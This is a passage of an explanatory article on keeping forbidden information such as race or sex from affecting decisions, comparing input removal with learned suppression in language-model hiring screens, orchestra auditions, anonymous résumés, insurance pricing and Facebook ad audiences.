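# Removing forbidden information from an AI system's inputs, or training the system to ignore it

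## What it means to remove an input and to suppress it

Some information should not affect a decision even when it is available: a job applicant's race, the name on an exam script, or the result of an election that a model must forecast as if voting had not begun. Designers of AI systems can keep such information from affecting a decision in two ways. They can prevent it from reaching the system, as an orchestra does when it auditions violinists behind a screen, or they can let it in and instruct, train or edit the system so that the information does not change the result. Much of the research concerns protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex that should not affect a decision under law or policy, and the most common example is hiring.

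Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applicants. The employer gives it a résumé, reminds it that discrimination is illegal, and asks it to answer Yes or No to whether the applicant should get an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025) built their experiments in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* on this exchange, using real résumés with names chosen to signal race and sex. Seeing where race could stop affecting the decision requires a rough picture of how the model gets from the résumé to its answer.

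A language model computes which word is likely to come next in a text. It starts from a prompt, which here contains the employer's instructions and the résumé. The model turns each piece of the prompt into a long list of numbers, and successive layers of computation transform these lists until the last layer gives a probability to every possible next word, including "Yes" and "No". The intermediate lists are the model's activations, and they last only while the model is working on that prompt. The weights, which are the numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input, stay the same from one prompt to the next. Developers set the weights by training. They first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to shape it into an assistant. Pretraining also brings in associations that nobody chose, and *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through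 Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) gives the example of an association between Muslims and terrorism. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights and therefore how the model treats every later résumé.

### Five places to intervene

The earliest place to exclude race is the training data. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 prompts chosen so that no conversation referred to a human being. The model had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the exclusion applied only to the fine-tuning data.

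Redaction means deleting or masking passages of an input before a model receives it. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), for example, a parser masks personal information in every résumé and converts it to a standard format. Paper forms have long worked on the same principle. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) requires employers to keep data on applicants' race and sex, but any form that collects the data must be separate or detachable from the application.

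The employer can also leave the résumé unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to disregard race. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

The researchers then changed the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". For each new résumé, they shifted the activations to the midpoint along that direction. This is a form of concept erasure, which alters internal representations so that an attribute can no longer be read from them.

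The last place to intervene is the model's weights. Demir and colleagues trained their model on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, to shrink the gap in scored quality between the two sets of answers. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues, 2025) adapts unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. Given a question such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, the method lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer ("women"), raises that of the alternative ("men"), and penalizes any difference between the two probabilities.

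Input removal means taking the information out before the system receives it, at run time or in training. Learned suppression means leaving the information available and making the system ignore it, by instructing it, training it or editing its internals.

| Place | Intervention | Kind | What the model still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out texts that mention race | Removal | Whatever the prompt states |
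| Résumé | Delete or mask identifying passages | Removal | Clues in the remaining text; associations from training |
| Prompt | Add an instruction to disregard race | Suppression | The full résumé |
| Activations | Shift them to a neutral midpoint | Suppression | The full résumé, with part of its internal trace altered |
| Weights | Fine-tune on matched pairs, or unlearn | Suppression | The full résumé |

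Other authors classify these methods differently. Karvonen and Marks contrast telling a model not to use race with removing its ability to represent race, and under that distinction their own edit is removal. Here it counts as suppression, because the applicant's name still enters the model and the edit has to neutralize it on every résumé. Machine learning researchers commonly sort methods by stage. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) lists pre-processing of data, changes to training, changes while the model runs and corrections to its results, and counts prompts as data. Deleting a name from the prompt and adding "ignore the name" to it would therefore both be pre-processing, although the model receives the name only in the second case. Corrections to results are neither removal nor suppression. For example, an employer who sets different cut-off scores for different groups excludes no information, and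 needs to know each applicant's group.

One method falls between removing an input and suppressing it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. A model that has been told an applicant's race can rewrite the case without it, send that version to the copy and receive its answer. This is input removal for the copy, so whatever was redacted has no effect on its answer "by construction". But the first model has to call the tool, redact properly and accept the answer. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender, it called its copy in only 24 percent of cases, and it left gendered pronouns in about a third of its redactions.

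Whether this counts as blinding or suppression is best judged by which model gives the final answer. If the copy's answer is final, this is blinding, because the model that decides never receives the forbidden information. If the first model can override the copy, the system still relies on suppression, and the copy's blinded answer is only advice. The system is clearly blinded when the redacting model has no say in the decision. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes one such program, bc2, which uses a language model to remove race-related passages from police reports before a California prosecutor reads them and makes an initial charging decision.

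### Attribute, permitted inputs, output

Let A be the attribute, X the permitted inputs and Ŷ the output, where the hat marks the system's verdict, which may differ from the truth about the applicant. A system given both X and A computes Ŷ = f(X, A). Removal replaces this with Ŷ = f(X). Suppression keeps A as an input but aims for a function that ignores it, so that f(X, a) = f(X, a′) for any two values a and a′, such as two races. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists fairness through unawareness among the standard definitions of fairness. This definition requires only that A not be an explicit input.

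X usually still contains information about A. A proxy is a permitted input from which someone could wholly or partly infer the forbidden information. The California Civil Rights Council has a narrower legal definition, "a characteristic or category closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", which fits a single revealing fact better than many weak clues that identify the applicant's group in combination. Karvonen and Marks used membership of a Morehouse College alumni network as a proxy for race, since Morehouse has a mostly Black student body. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that the languages on anonymized résumés in Singapore were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to infer gender.

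A proxy is different from a redaction error. If bc2 leaves the word "Black" in a description of a suspect, it has made a redaction error. If it deletes every such word but leaves a street address in a mostly Black neighborhood, the address is a proxy for race, even though software meant to do only what California's mandate requires would have made no error. Walia and colleagues test for the two separately. Fixing redaction errors takes better software, while removing proxies takes a longer list of things to delete. But proxies often carry legitimate information too, which a longer list would also delete. For example, a college affiliation may hint at a person's race and also reflect their training.

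### Recoverability, influence and outcome disparity

Arguments about exclusion go wrong most often by sliding between three different quantities.

Recoverability is how well someone could predict A from what remains in X. One can measure it by training a predictor or asking a capable model to guess A, then comparing its success with chance. Walia and colleagues do this by predicting an arrested person's race from the redacted police narrative.

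A model's decision can be independent of A even when A is easy to recover from the input. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés that varied only in an "additional information" section, which hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. Nine models named the intended background 75.7 percent of the time on average. Yet when models scored the résumés for suitability, the researchers could bound any common difference between minority and Anglo versions at less than 0.13 points out of 100.

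Influence is how much Ŷ changes when only A changes, and it can be tested by swapping A, holding X fixed and comparing outputs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, each prompted as two kinds of recruiter, estimated a salary for every version. In all ten combinations of model and recruiter prompt, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent.

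Changing only A in a swap test is difficult. The male and female versions in that experiment differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The tester must therefore decide whether "decisive" belongs to A or to X, and that choice changes the measured influence of A. The response format also affects the result. When Chen and Xiao forced models to pick one of two candidates, minority résumés appeared to be at a severe disadvantage, which disappeared once they allowed ties.

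A close relative of the swap test compares the output with A stated against the output with A absent. Christian and Mazor used this blinded baseline, and it caught something that a swap alone would miss: merely mentioning race and gender made one of their models more inclined to answer Yes on average. Counterfactual fairness, a standard that Demir and colleagues start from, is more demanding than either. It requires, for every possible outcome o,

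P(Ŷₐ = o | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = o | X = x, A = a),

where Ŷₐ′ is the output the same person would have received had A been a′. Read causally, that includes whatever else in the person's life A would have altered, such as schooling. A swap test changes the words on the page and leaves the schooling as it was.

Influence can exist without the other two quantities. Suppose a model adds five points for women who apply for nursing jobs and subtracts five for women who apply for engineering jobs. Equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply for each, and one line of the application states the applicant's sex. If that line were deleted, nobody could guess the applicant's sex from the rest of the application better than chance. The overall hiring rates of men and women can match exactly even though individual applicants win or lose jobs because of their sex.

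Outcome disparity is a difference in results between groups, whatever its cause. The test compares the groups' results, often their selection rates. American regulators have long used a "four-fifths rule", which flags a group selected at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) point out in *PopResume* that such a comparison cannot distinguish a gap due to qualifications from one due to names and addresses, and legal liability can depend on that distinction.

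Disparity can arise by luck, without recoverability or influence. An employer who draws five names from a hat holding five men and five women will pick at least four of the same sex about one time in five. Over a large population, luck averages out. If the system computes Ŷ from X alone and the groups' results still differ, X must carry some information about A, since the result is itself a clue to the group. The clue can be very weak. Suppose a job requires a license that 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another hold, and the groups are the same size. Selection rates then differ by ten percentage points, but guessing someone's group from the license alone is right only 55 percent of the time.

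### Three positions

People who agree that the forbidden information, A, should not sway the decision disagree about how to exclude it. Some think the system should never receive A, because it cannot directly use what it does not have. Others think omitting A is not enough, because proxies and unequal outcomes remain, and that fair treatment may require collecting A and taking it into account. A third group would let the system receive A but train or edit it to ignore A and its proxies wherever A is irrelevant to the task.

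## The case for removal

A system cannot use information it does not receive. If a hiring model's input omits an applicant's race, the model cannot read the race there and mark the applicant down for it, however biased its weights are. This reasoning does not depend on how the model works or how the employer words the prompt, so it still holds when the employer switches models. An employer who relies on an instruction or on fine-tuning has to test again after a switch, because a method that worked on one model may fail on the next.

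An outsider, such as a regulator, can also check whether race was removed just by reading the text given to the model. Walia and colleagues checked redacted police reports this way, using a second language model and a sample of human reviewers to look for passages that the redaction had missed. If the input included race and the employer says the model ignored it, reading the input can't show whether that is true. The regulator would have to run swap tests on many cases, and the results would apply only to that model and to similar cases.

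"Receive" has to cover every way information can enter the system. A forecasting model may have learned an election result during pretraining, and a hiring model with a search tool may look an applicant up on the web. Deleting a line from the prompt prevents neither. For an ordinary applicant who does not appear in the training data, and a model without a search tool, the prompt is the only source of information about the applicant, and removal then comes with two mathematical guarantees. People often cite the guarantee about the deleted field as if it were a guarantee about the results of whole groups, which is much harder to get.

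### The deleted field cannot change the output

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Suppose two cases, (x, a) and (x, a′), have the same permitted inputs and differ only in the forbidden attribute. After removal, the system receives x in both cases, so it returns f(x) in both.

Suppose two nurses apply for a job. Each has a license and six years of experience, and their forms differ only in that one states "female" and the other "male". The employer's model gives ten points for each year of experience and subtracts five if the form states "female", so the nurses score 55 and 60. If the field is removed, the model receives the same text for both nurses and gives each of them 60. A far more complicated model would also give them the same score, although nobody could predict what that score would be.

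Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce Yes on one run and No on the next. The guarantee then applies to the probability of each answer, so if one nurse has a 70 percent chance of a Yes, the other does too.

The guarantee applies only when two cases differ only in the removed field. If one nurse also lists a women's choir, the two forms still differ after the deletion, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The deletion must also look the same in both forms. Software that covers each word with a bar of matching length would leave a longer bar over "female" than over "male", and a model could learn to tell the two bars apart.

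### The data-processing inequality

Real applicants almost never differ in only one field. Finding out whether results across a pool of applicants are related to sex requires measuring how much the input reveals about sex and how much of that information reaches the output.

Mutual information is such a measure. It is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. For the permitted inputs X and the attribute A,

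I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about A before anyone looks at X, and H(A|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If there are two equally common groups and X always gives the group away, I(X;A) is one bit. If X and A are unrelated, it is zero.

When a system computes its output from X alone, the data-processing inequality states that

I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(X;A).

Processing can pass on information about A or lose it, but it cannot add any.

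In a simple example, four women and four men apply for a loan, and the model receives only which half of the city each lives in. Three of the women and one of the men live in the north, and the rest live in the south. Before seeing the address, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about an applicant's sex. An applicant from the north is three times as likely to be a woman as a man, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The same amount remains for an applicant from the south, who is three times as likely to be a man. The address therefore carries 0.19 bits of information about sex.

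If the model approves everyone in the north, its output reveals the address exactly, so it carries the same 0.19 bits about sex that the address does. Three of the four women get loans, and one of the four men. If the model tosses a coin for each northerner and rejects all southerners, its output carries only 0.06 bits about sex. No rule that uses only the address can carry more than 0.19 bits. If two women and two men lived in each half of the city, the address would carry no information about sex, and neither would the output of any such rule.

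Removal guarantees full independence only when I(X;A) is zero. Otherwise, any independence depends on the particular rule the system applies, and someone has to test for it.

A low bound in bits can also sound more reassuring than it should. The license, held by 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, carries only about 0.007 bits about an applicant's group, but requiring it still creates the ten-point gap described earlier.

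### People who try to disregard what they know

Removal is attractive partly because decision makers have trouble disregarding a fact they already know. Psychologists have studied this most directly through hindsight bias. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some people how an event turned out and then ask how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand. Their answers lean toward the outcome they now know. In the research that Christian and Mazor review, both children and adults have this difficulty, and it persists when experimenters tell participants to overcome it or pay them to act as if they did not know.

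Courts face the same problem when a witness mentions inadmissible evidence. The judge usually tells the jurors to disregard it. To test whether this works, researchers give mock jurors the same admissible evidence, let some of them also hear the inadmissible item, and compare the verdicts. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect.

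Jurors told to ignore evidence can err in either direction. *Can jurors ignore inadmissible evidence* describes some who tried so hard to discount prejudicial evidence that they slanted their thinking in favor of the defendant. This makes the error hard to correct, because a court cannot know whether a jury has used the evidence or overcorrected for it. Appeals courts still accept the instruction to disregard evidence as a sufficient safeguard, according to *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*. Once jurors have heard the evidence, the main alternative is a new trial.

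These studies probably overstate how badly people would do at ignoring an applicant's race. A confession that the police obtained illegally may still be true, so a juror can have a reason to use it. Steblay and colleagues found that jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible, which suggests that jurors fail partly because they are unwilling to ignore it. The hindsight experiments are better evidence of inability, since participants had little to gain from failing. None of this proves that a language model will fail in the same way, but Christian and Mazor found that two models told to ignore race and gender did not give the same answers as they did without that information.

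### The orchestra's screen

The best-known human example of removal is the blind audition. From the early 1970s to the late 1980s, most major American orchestras began putting a screen between the players and the jury in the preliminary round. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used this change to test for bias against women.

The orchestras tried to keep clues to a player's identity from passing the screen. Players had numbers, and only the personnel manager knew the matching names. Some orchestras rolled out a carpet to muffle footsteps, and where there was no carpet, the manager might ask a woman to take off her shoes and then make the sound of footsteps for her. Each candidate played set excerpts for five to ten minutes, which left little room for a recognizable style. Musicians told Goldin and Rouse that jurors who tried to guess a player's identity were wrong more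 often than not. In the notation above, the orchestras had removed A and then worked to make I(X;A) small, while X still contained nearly everything the jury wanted to judge.

The audition records came from eight orchestras and covered 7,065 musicians. Screens at first appeared to put women at a disadvantage. In completely blind auditions, women's chance of being hired was 2.2 percentage points below men's, while in other auditions it was 0.6 points above. Goldin and Rouse suspected that the screen had attracted more women who were less qualified, but they could not show this directly, so they compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen.

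| Stage | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Hired from the whole audition | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Goldin and Rouse concluded that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent and her chance of winning a final severalfold. Both figures became famous, but the second is based on very few auditions, with four successes in 17 attempts behind a screen and two in 23 without one.

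After adjusting for the year and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen improved women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in preliminaries without a semifinal and by 33 points in finals. The standard errors, which measure how far chance typically throws an estimate off, were 7 and 18 points. Both estimates are less than twice their standard errors, the usual rule of thumb for ruling out chance. In semifinals the screen appeared to hurt women by 24 points, with a standard error of 13. The estimated effect on being hired was about one point, with a slightly larger standard error.

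Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some results fell short of statistical significance and that the semifinal result went the other way. According to Reason's *Junk science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman later called the results "not very impressive at all" and could not work out where the 50 percent figure came from. (It probably comes from the table, where 28.6 is 48 percent more than 19.3.) The blog post *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* objects that the main analysis contains at least eight tests, so one of them could easily look significant by luck. The post applies a standard but strict correction, multiplying the only p-value below the conventional 0.05 threshold, 0.042, by eight. The result is about 0.33, well short of significance.

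In *Can blind auditions help women succeed?*, Flam (2019) replies that data too noisy to establish an effect do not show that there was none. That is correct, but the size of the effect remains unknown. Flam also cites the competition for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope. After the organizers removed identifying information from proposals, women had a higher success rate than men for the first time in the 18 years of records, and researchers at lesser-known institutions received more time. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same period may have contributed.

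A later study of French auditions shows more clearly what a screen removes. *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,339 performances from after the first round, using records from 13 orchestras between 2001 and 2021. Juries who could see the players favored whichever sex was in the majority on that instrument. In the fitted model, on an instrument where 10 percent of players are women, a woman's odds of passing are about one and a half times a man's behind the screen and about half a man's in full view. Where 75 percent are women, the pattern reverses, and men do better behind the screen.

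Parodi and colleagues suggest that women who persist with the trombone, like men who persist with the harp, have come through years of discouragement and are better players on average. Their estimates assume that juries cannot detect a player's sex through the screen and that candidates do not choose auditions based on whether a screen is used. The interaction between sex, screen and instrument is significant at the 1 percent level, which is stronger evidence than anything in the American data. It also means that a screen does not always help the same sex. The screen removes whatever advantage the jury was giving, and flute and trombone juries were giving it to different sexes. Screens may affect racial bias in a similar way. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, found that American orchestras hired more Asian musicians after adopting blind auditions.

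### When blinding takes away an advantage

France's public employment service ran a randomized trial of anonymous résumés, with a result its designers had not expected. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* describes how the service randomly assigned job postings to one of two procedures. For some postings it sent employers ordinary résumés, and for the others it first removed the name, sex, age, address, marital status and other identifying details. In this trial, "minority candidates" meant immigrants, children of immigrants, and people living in deprived neighborhoods.

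With ordinary résumés, minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates. Anonymous résumés widened the gap by 10.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six. Anonymity did weaken the tendency of men to recruit men and women to recruit women.

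Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) offer two explanations in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. One is that participation was voluntary, and the firms that agreed may have been unusually well disposed to minority candidates. An employer determined to reject applicants with North African names had reason to stay out. Random assignment made the comparison fair among participating firms, but it could not show what anonymity would do in the firms that refused.

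The other explanation is that recruiters had been giving less weight to flaws in a résumé when the applicant's name or address suggested a reason for them. A recruiter who sees a foreign name may attribute mistakes in French to its being the applicant's second language, and one who sees an address in a poor district may attribute a long gap between jobs to a lack of local work. Anonymity hides the name and address but leaves the flaws, which then look like carelessness.

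*Going Blind to See More Clearly*, a 2017 paper by Hiscox and colleagues, reports a large randomized trial in the Australian Public Service. Public servants shortlisted candidates from applications that either did or did not identify them. They favored women and members of minorities when they could see who was applying, so removing the identifying details lowered those candidates' chances. This result is compatible with Goldin and Rouse's, although *Reason* presents the two as contradictory. American orchestra juries in the 1970s may have favored men, and Australian officials four decades later may have favored women, but blinding would remove either preference.

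Defenders of removal can therefore reply that blinding worked as intended in both trials. It stopped identity from affecting the decision, and it revealed that identity had been helping the people the policy was meant to protect. A government that wants to favor those applicants can do so through a rule that others can inspect and contest, instead of relying on the sympathy of individual recruiters. Defenders can also argue for making blinding compulsory, as California has done for prosecutors' initial charging decisions, so that the least sympathetic decision makers cannot opt out.

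This reply works better for Australia than for France. If Australian officials preferred some candidates only because of who they were, blinding removed a preference that the rules may not have allowed. But a French recruiter who considered a candidate's neighborhood when assessing a gap in employment may have been judging that candidate more accurately. Blinding removed this context along with the bias, and an employer cannot easily restore it. A note saying that French is the applicant's second language, or that jobs are scarce where the applicant lives, would provide the context but also reveal much of what the anonymous résumé was meant to hide.

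## The case that leaving the attribute out is not enough

Anonymous résumés still contain clues to an applicant's background, such as a long gap between jobs or mistakes in French. Critics of removal cite such clues when they reject the standard of fairness through unawareness. A lender can meet that standard just by omitting race, while still using postal codes, employment histories and spending patterns, which can act as proxies for race, as Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues point out in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026).

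*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the classic objection to leaving the attribute out, a standard it calls "fairness through blindness". It describes the leftover clues as a redundant encoding, meaning that other data also record the attribute. Its example is a Facebook profile with one field for the user's sex and another for the sex the user is interested in. Deleting both fields would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, because months or years of his online activity remain. An informal study cited in the paper predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends.

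A model can use a proxy for a forbidden attribute without anyone intending it or knowing about it. A bank that practices redlining, denying services to a neighborhood because of who lives there, has chosen its proxy, but a learning algorithm can arrive at one just through training for accuracy. Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, describe this as a by-product of minimizing error. If race helps to predict the outcome, and other inputs partly reveal race, a model that uses those inputs will make smaller errors than one that does not.

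One example of the problem uses 5,278 criminal records from Florida. A model predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years of release, using age, sex, charge severity, number of prior offenses and length of stay. It does not receive race, but its average prediction is 0.543 for African Americans and 0.438 for Caucasians.

That outcome disparity does not prove that the model was inferring race. African Americans in the data had more prior offenses on average, and prior offenses were strongly correlated with rearrest, so a model that used prior offenses only to predict rearrest, and not to infer race, could also have produced a gap. Distinguishing between these explanations requires separating what an input reveals about the outcome from what it reveals about the person's group. Actuaries have found a way to do this for insurance prices.

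### How a price without the attribute still depends on it

Insurers try to charge each customer the expected cost of that customer's claims, but the law forbids them to use some characteristics that predict this cost. European Union rules forbid pricing by sex, either directly or indirectly, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues explain in *Insurance Pricing* (2023). The same researchers had already defined direct and indirect discrimination mathematically in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022). According to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), they were the first to do so.

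Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims and X the permitted inputs, as before. Actuaries write D for the protected attribute, which earlier formulas called A. The most accurate price uses everything:

μ(x,d) = E[Y | X = x, D = d].

This price is the average cost of customers with characteristics x in group d. It discriminates directly, because two customers with the same x pay different prices if their groups differ.

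An insurer that drops D charges E[Y | x], the average cost of all customers with characteristics x. Those customers come from different groups, so the overall average is the average for each group, weighted by the group's share of customers with that x:

E[Y | x] = Σ μ(x,d) P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the groups d. The last term is the probability that a customer belongs to group d, given x. The insurer never has to calculate this probability, or know that it matters. Any model that predicts costs accurately from x alone has taken it into account.

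Suppose customers in group 0 cost 100 on average and customers in group 1 cost 200, whatever x is. The groups are the same size, and x has two equally common values, a and b. Of the customers with x = a, 80 percent belong to group 1, and of those with x = b, 20 percent do. The prices without D are then

- for x = a: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 180
- for x = b: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120

x has no effect on anyone's costs, and it changes the price by 60 only because it helps predict the customer's group.

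Training rewards the model for guessing a customer's group. A flat price of 150 differs from every customer's expected cost by 50, so the average squared error is 2,500. Prices of 180 and 120 reduce it to 1,600. Chance variation in individual claims adds the same amount to both figures. A model trained to minimize squared error will therefore move away from the flat price, even though its training data doesn't identify the groups.

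Group 1 customers pay 168 on average and group 0 customers pay 132. Some individual prices are far from expected claims. A group 0 customer with x = a pays 180 for expected claims of 100 because they resemble group 1, while a group 1 customer with x = b pays 120 for expected claims of 200 because they resemble group 0.

Both guarantees of removal still hold, but x carries 0.28 bits about the group, and the price passes on all of it.

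### A price that does not guess the group

The remedy that Lindholm and colleagues propose keeps the expected cost for each group but changes the weights:

μ*(x) = Σ μ(x,d) P*(d).

The weights P*(d) are the same for every customer. They are usually each group's share of all customers, which here is one half. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022), the insurer first fits a model to past claims using both X and D. To price a policy, it then works out what a customer with this x would cost in each group and averages the results with the fixed weights. In the example, the price is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150, whether x is a or b.

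The insurer needs D to fit the model, but it does not need to know which group a new customer belongs to. At the moment of decision, an inspector therefore sees no difference between this price and the one that drops D, because both take only x as input. Deleting D from the training data as well leads to the prices of 180 and 120, because the model then cannot separate the effect of x from the effect of the group.

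The discrimination-free price is flat in this example only because x has no effect on costs. Suppose instead that x = a means high mileage, which adds 40 to the expected cost of any customer.

| Pricing rule | High mileage | Low mileage | Group 0, average price | Group 1, average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use D | 140 or 240 | 100 or 200 | 108 | 232 |
| Leave D out | 220 | 120 | 140 | 200 |
| Discrimination-free | 190 | 150 | 158 | 182 |

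If the price is set without D, the driver's group, a high-mileage driver pays 100 more than a low-mileage driver. Of that, 40 covers the cost of the extra mileage, and 60 comes from using mileage to guess the driver's group. Under the discrimination-free price, the high-mileage driver pays only the extra 40. Group 1 still pays 24 more on average, because more of its members drive a lot.

The two prices are equal in two situations. In the first, the group makes no difference to the expected cost once x is known, so μ(x,d) is the same for every group and the weights don't matter. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) gives a slightly stronger version of this condition, that Y is independent of D given X. In the second, x carries no information about the group, so P(d | x) is the group's overall share. Unawareness works well in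 either case, but an insurer generally needs some data on D to know whether either applies.

The method also takes the division between permitted and protected characteristics as given and assumes that the fitted costs are right. Lindholm and colleagues caution that a group with little data may receive inaccurate prices, a different form of discrimination that the formula does not address. For instance, if hardly anyone in group 0 drives a lot, the model has to extrapolate what such a customer would cost.

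The prices may also fail to cover the claims. Suppose high mileage adds 40 to the costs of group 1 only. The discrimination-free prices are then 170 and 150, which average 160, while the average claim costs 166. The insurer can close the gap by changing the weights, in this case by raising group 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.55. The insurer could also be left with costlier customers, because a group 0 customer in the original example pays 150 for expected claims of 100 and may buy less insurance as a result.

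The most obvious difficulty is getting D, since many insurers cannot or do not want to ask for a customer's ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs D for only part of the portfolio. It produces a cost estimate for every group at once and learns to predict the missing group labels. On synthetic data with all the labels available, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many labels were missing, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records. In Zhang and colleagues' approach, a trusted third party holds the labels, some of them randomly altered to protect privacy, so that the insurer never sees them.

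### Facebook's ad audiences without demographic inputs

The mechanism is easy to follow with two groups and one input, but a commercial system may have thousands of inputs. A legal settlement created an unusual opportunity to test the effect of leaving the attribute out of one such system.

Facebook let advertisers upload a list of people, such as existing customers, and used its Lookalike Audiences tool to find other users who resembled them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company over discrimination in housing ads. Under a March 2019 settlement, Facebook built a second version of the tool, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and employment ads. This version could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, the sex a user was interested in, or zip code. It could still compare users' online behavior.

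In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) gave both versions the same lists and compared the audiences they produced. Each list had 10,000 people from public voter records, either all from one group or from a mix of groups in known proportions. For gender and age, they ran the same ad to both audiences and used Facebook's statistics to see who had seen it. Facebook did not report race or political views, so for those they took a much larger list of voters from each group and measured what share of it fell inside each audience.

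| People on the uploaded list | What the researchers measured | With demographic inputs | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men | Men among those who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of Black / White voters in the audience | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of Black / White voters in the audience | 16.9% / 42.0% | 10.4% / 35.8% |
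| Democrats | Share of Democrats / Republicans in the audience | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| Republicans | Share of Democrats / Republicans in the audience | 28.1% / 50.0% | 25.0% / 47.0% |

Removing the inputs barely changed the gender results. The age results were similar, with an average age of 21.9 for both audiences built from people aged 18 to 24. The evidence on race is weaker because most people in each audience did not appear in the voter records. Sapiezynski and colleagues call it "only suggestive", although the same pattern appeared when they repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race.

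An all-female list is an extreme test, because the tool looked for people similar to those on the list, and all they were sure to share was their sex and being voters in one state. So the researchers also looked for recruits who resembled a company's current staff, as an employer might really do. They generated every possible Facebook company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, about 12.4 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they made a second list of 11,000 users from random American phone numbers. They built a Special Ad audience from each list and ran the same job ad to both. Men made up 88 percent of those who saw the ad in the audience based on Facebook's staff, compared with 54 percent in the other. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 percent, compared with 15 percent.

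The skew in who saw the ads came from the choice of audience and also from Facebook's predictions of which users would find each ad relevant. When the researchers aimed different ads at the same roughly balanced audience, the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were 72 percent women, and those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66 percent men. The researchers compared the two tools using the same ad, so these predictions do not explain why the tools' results were so similar.

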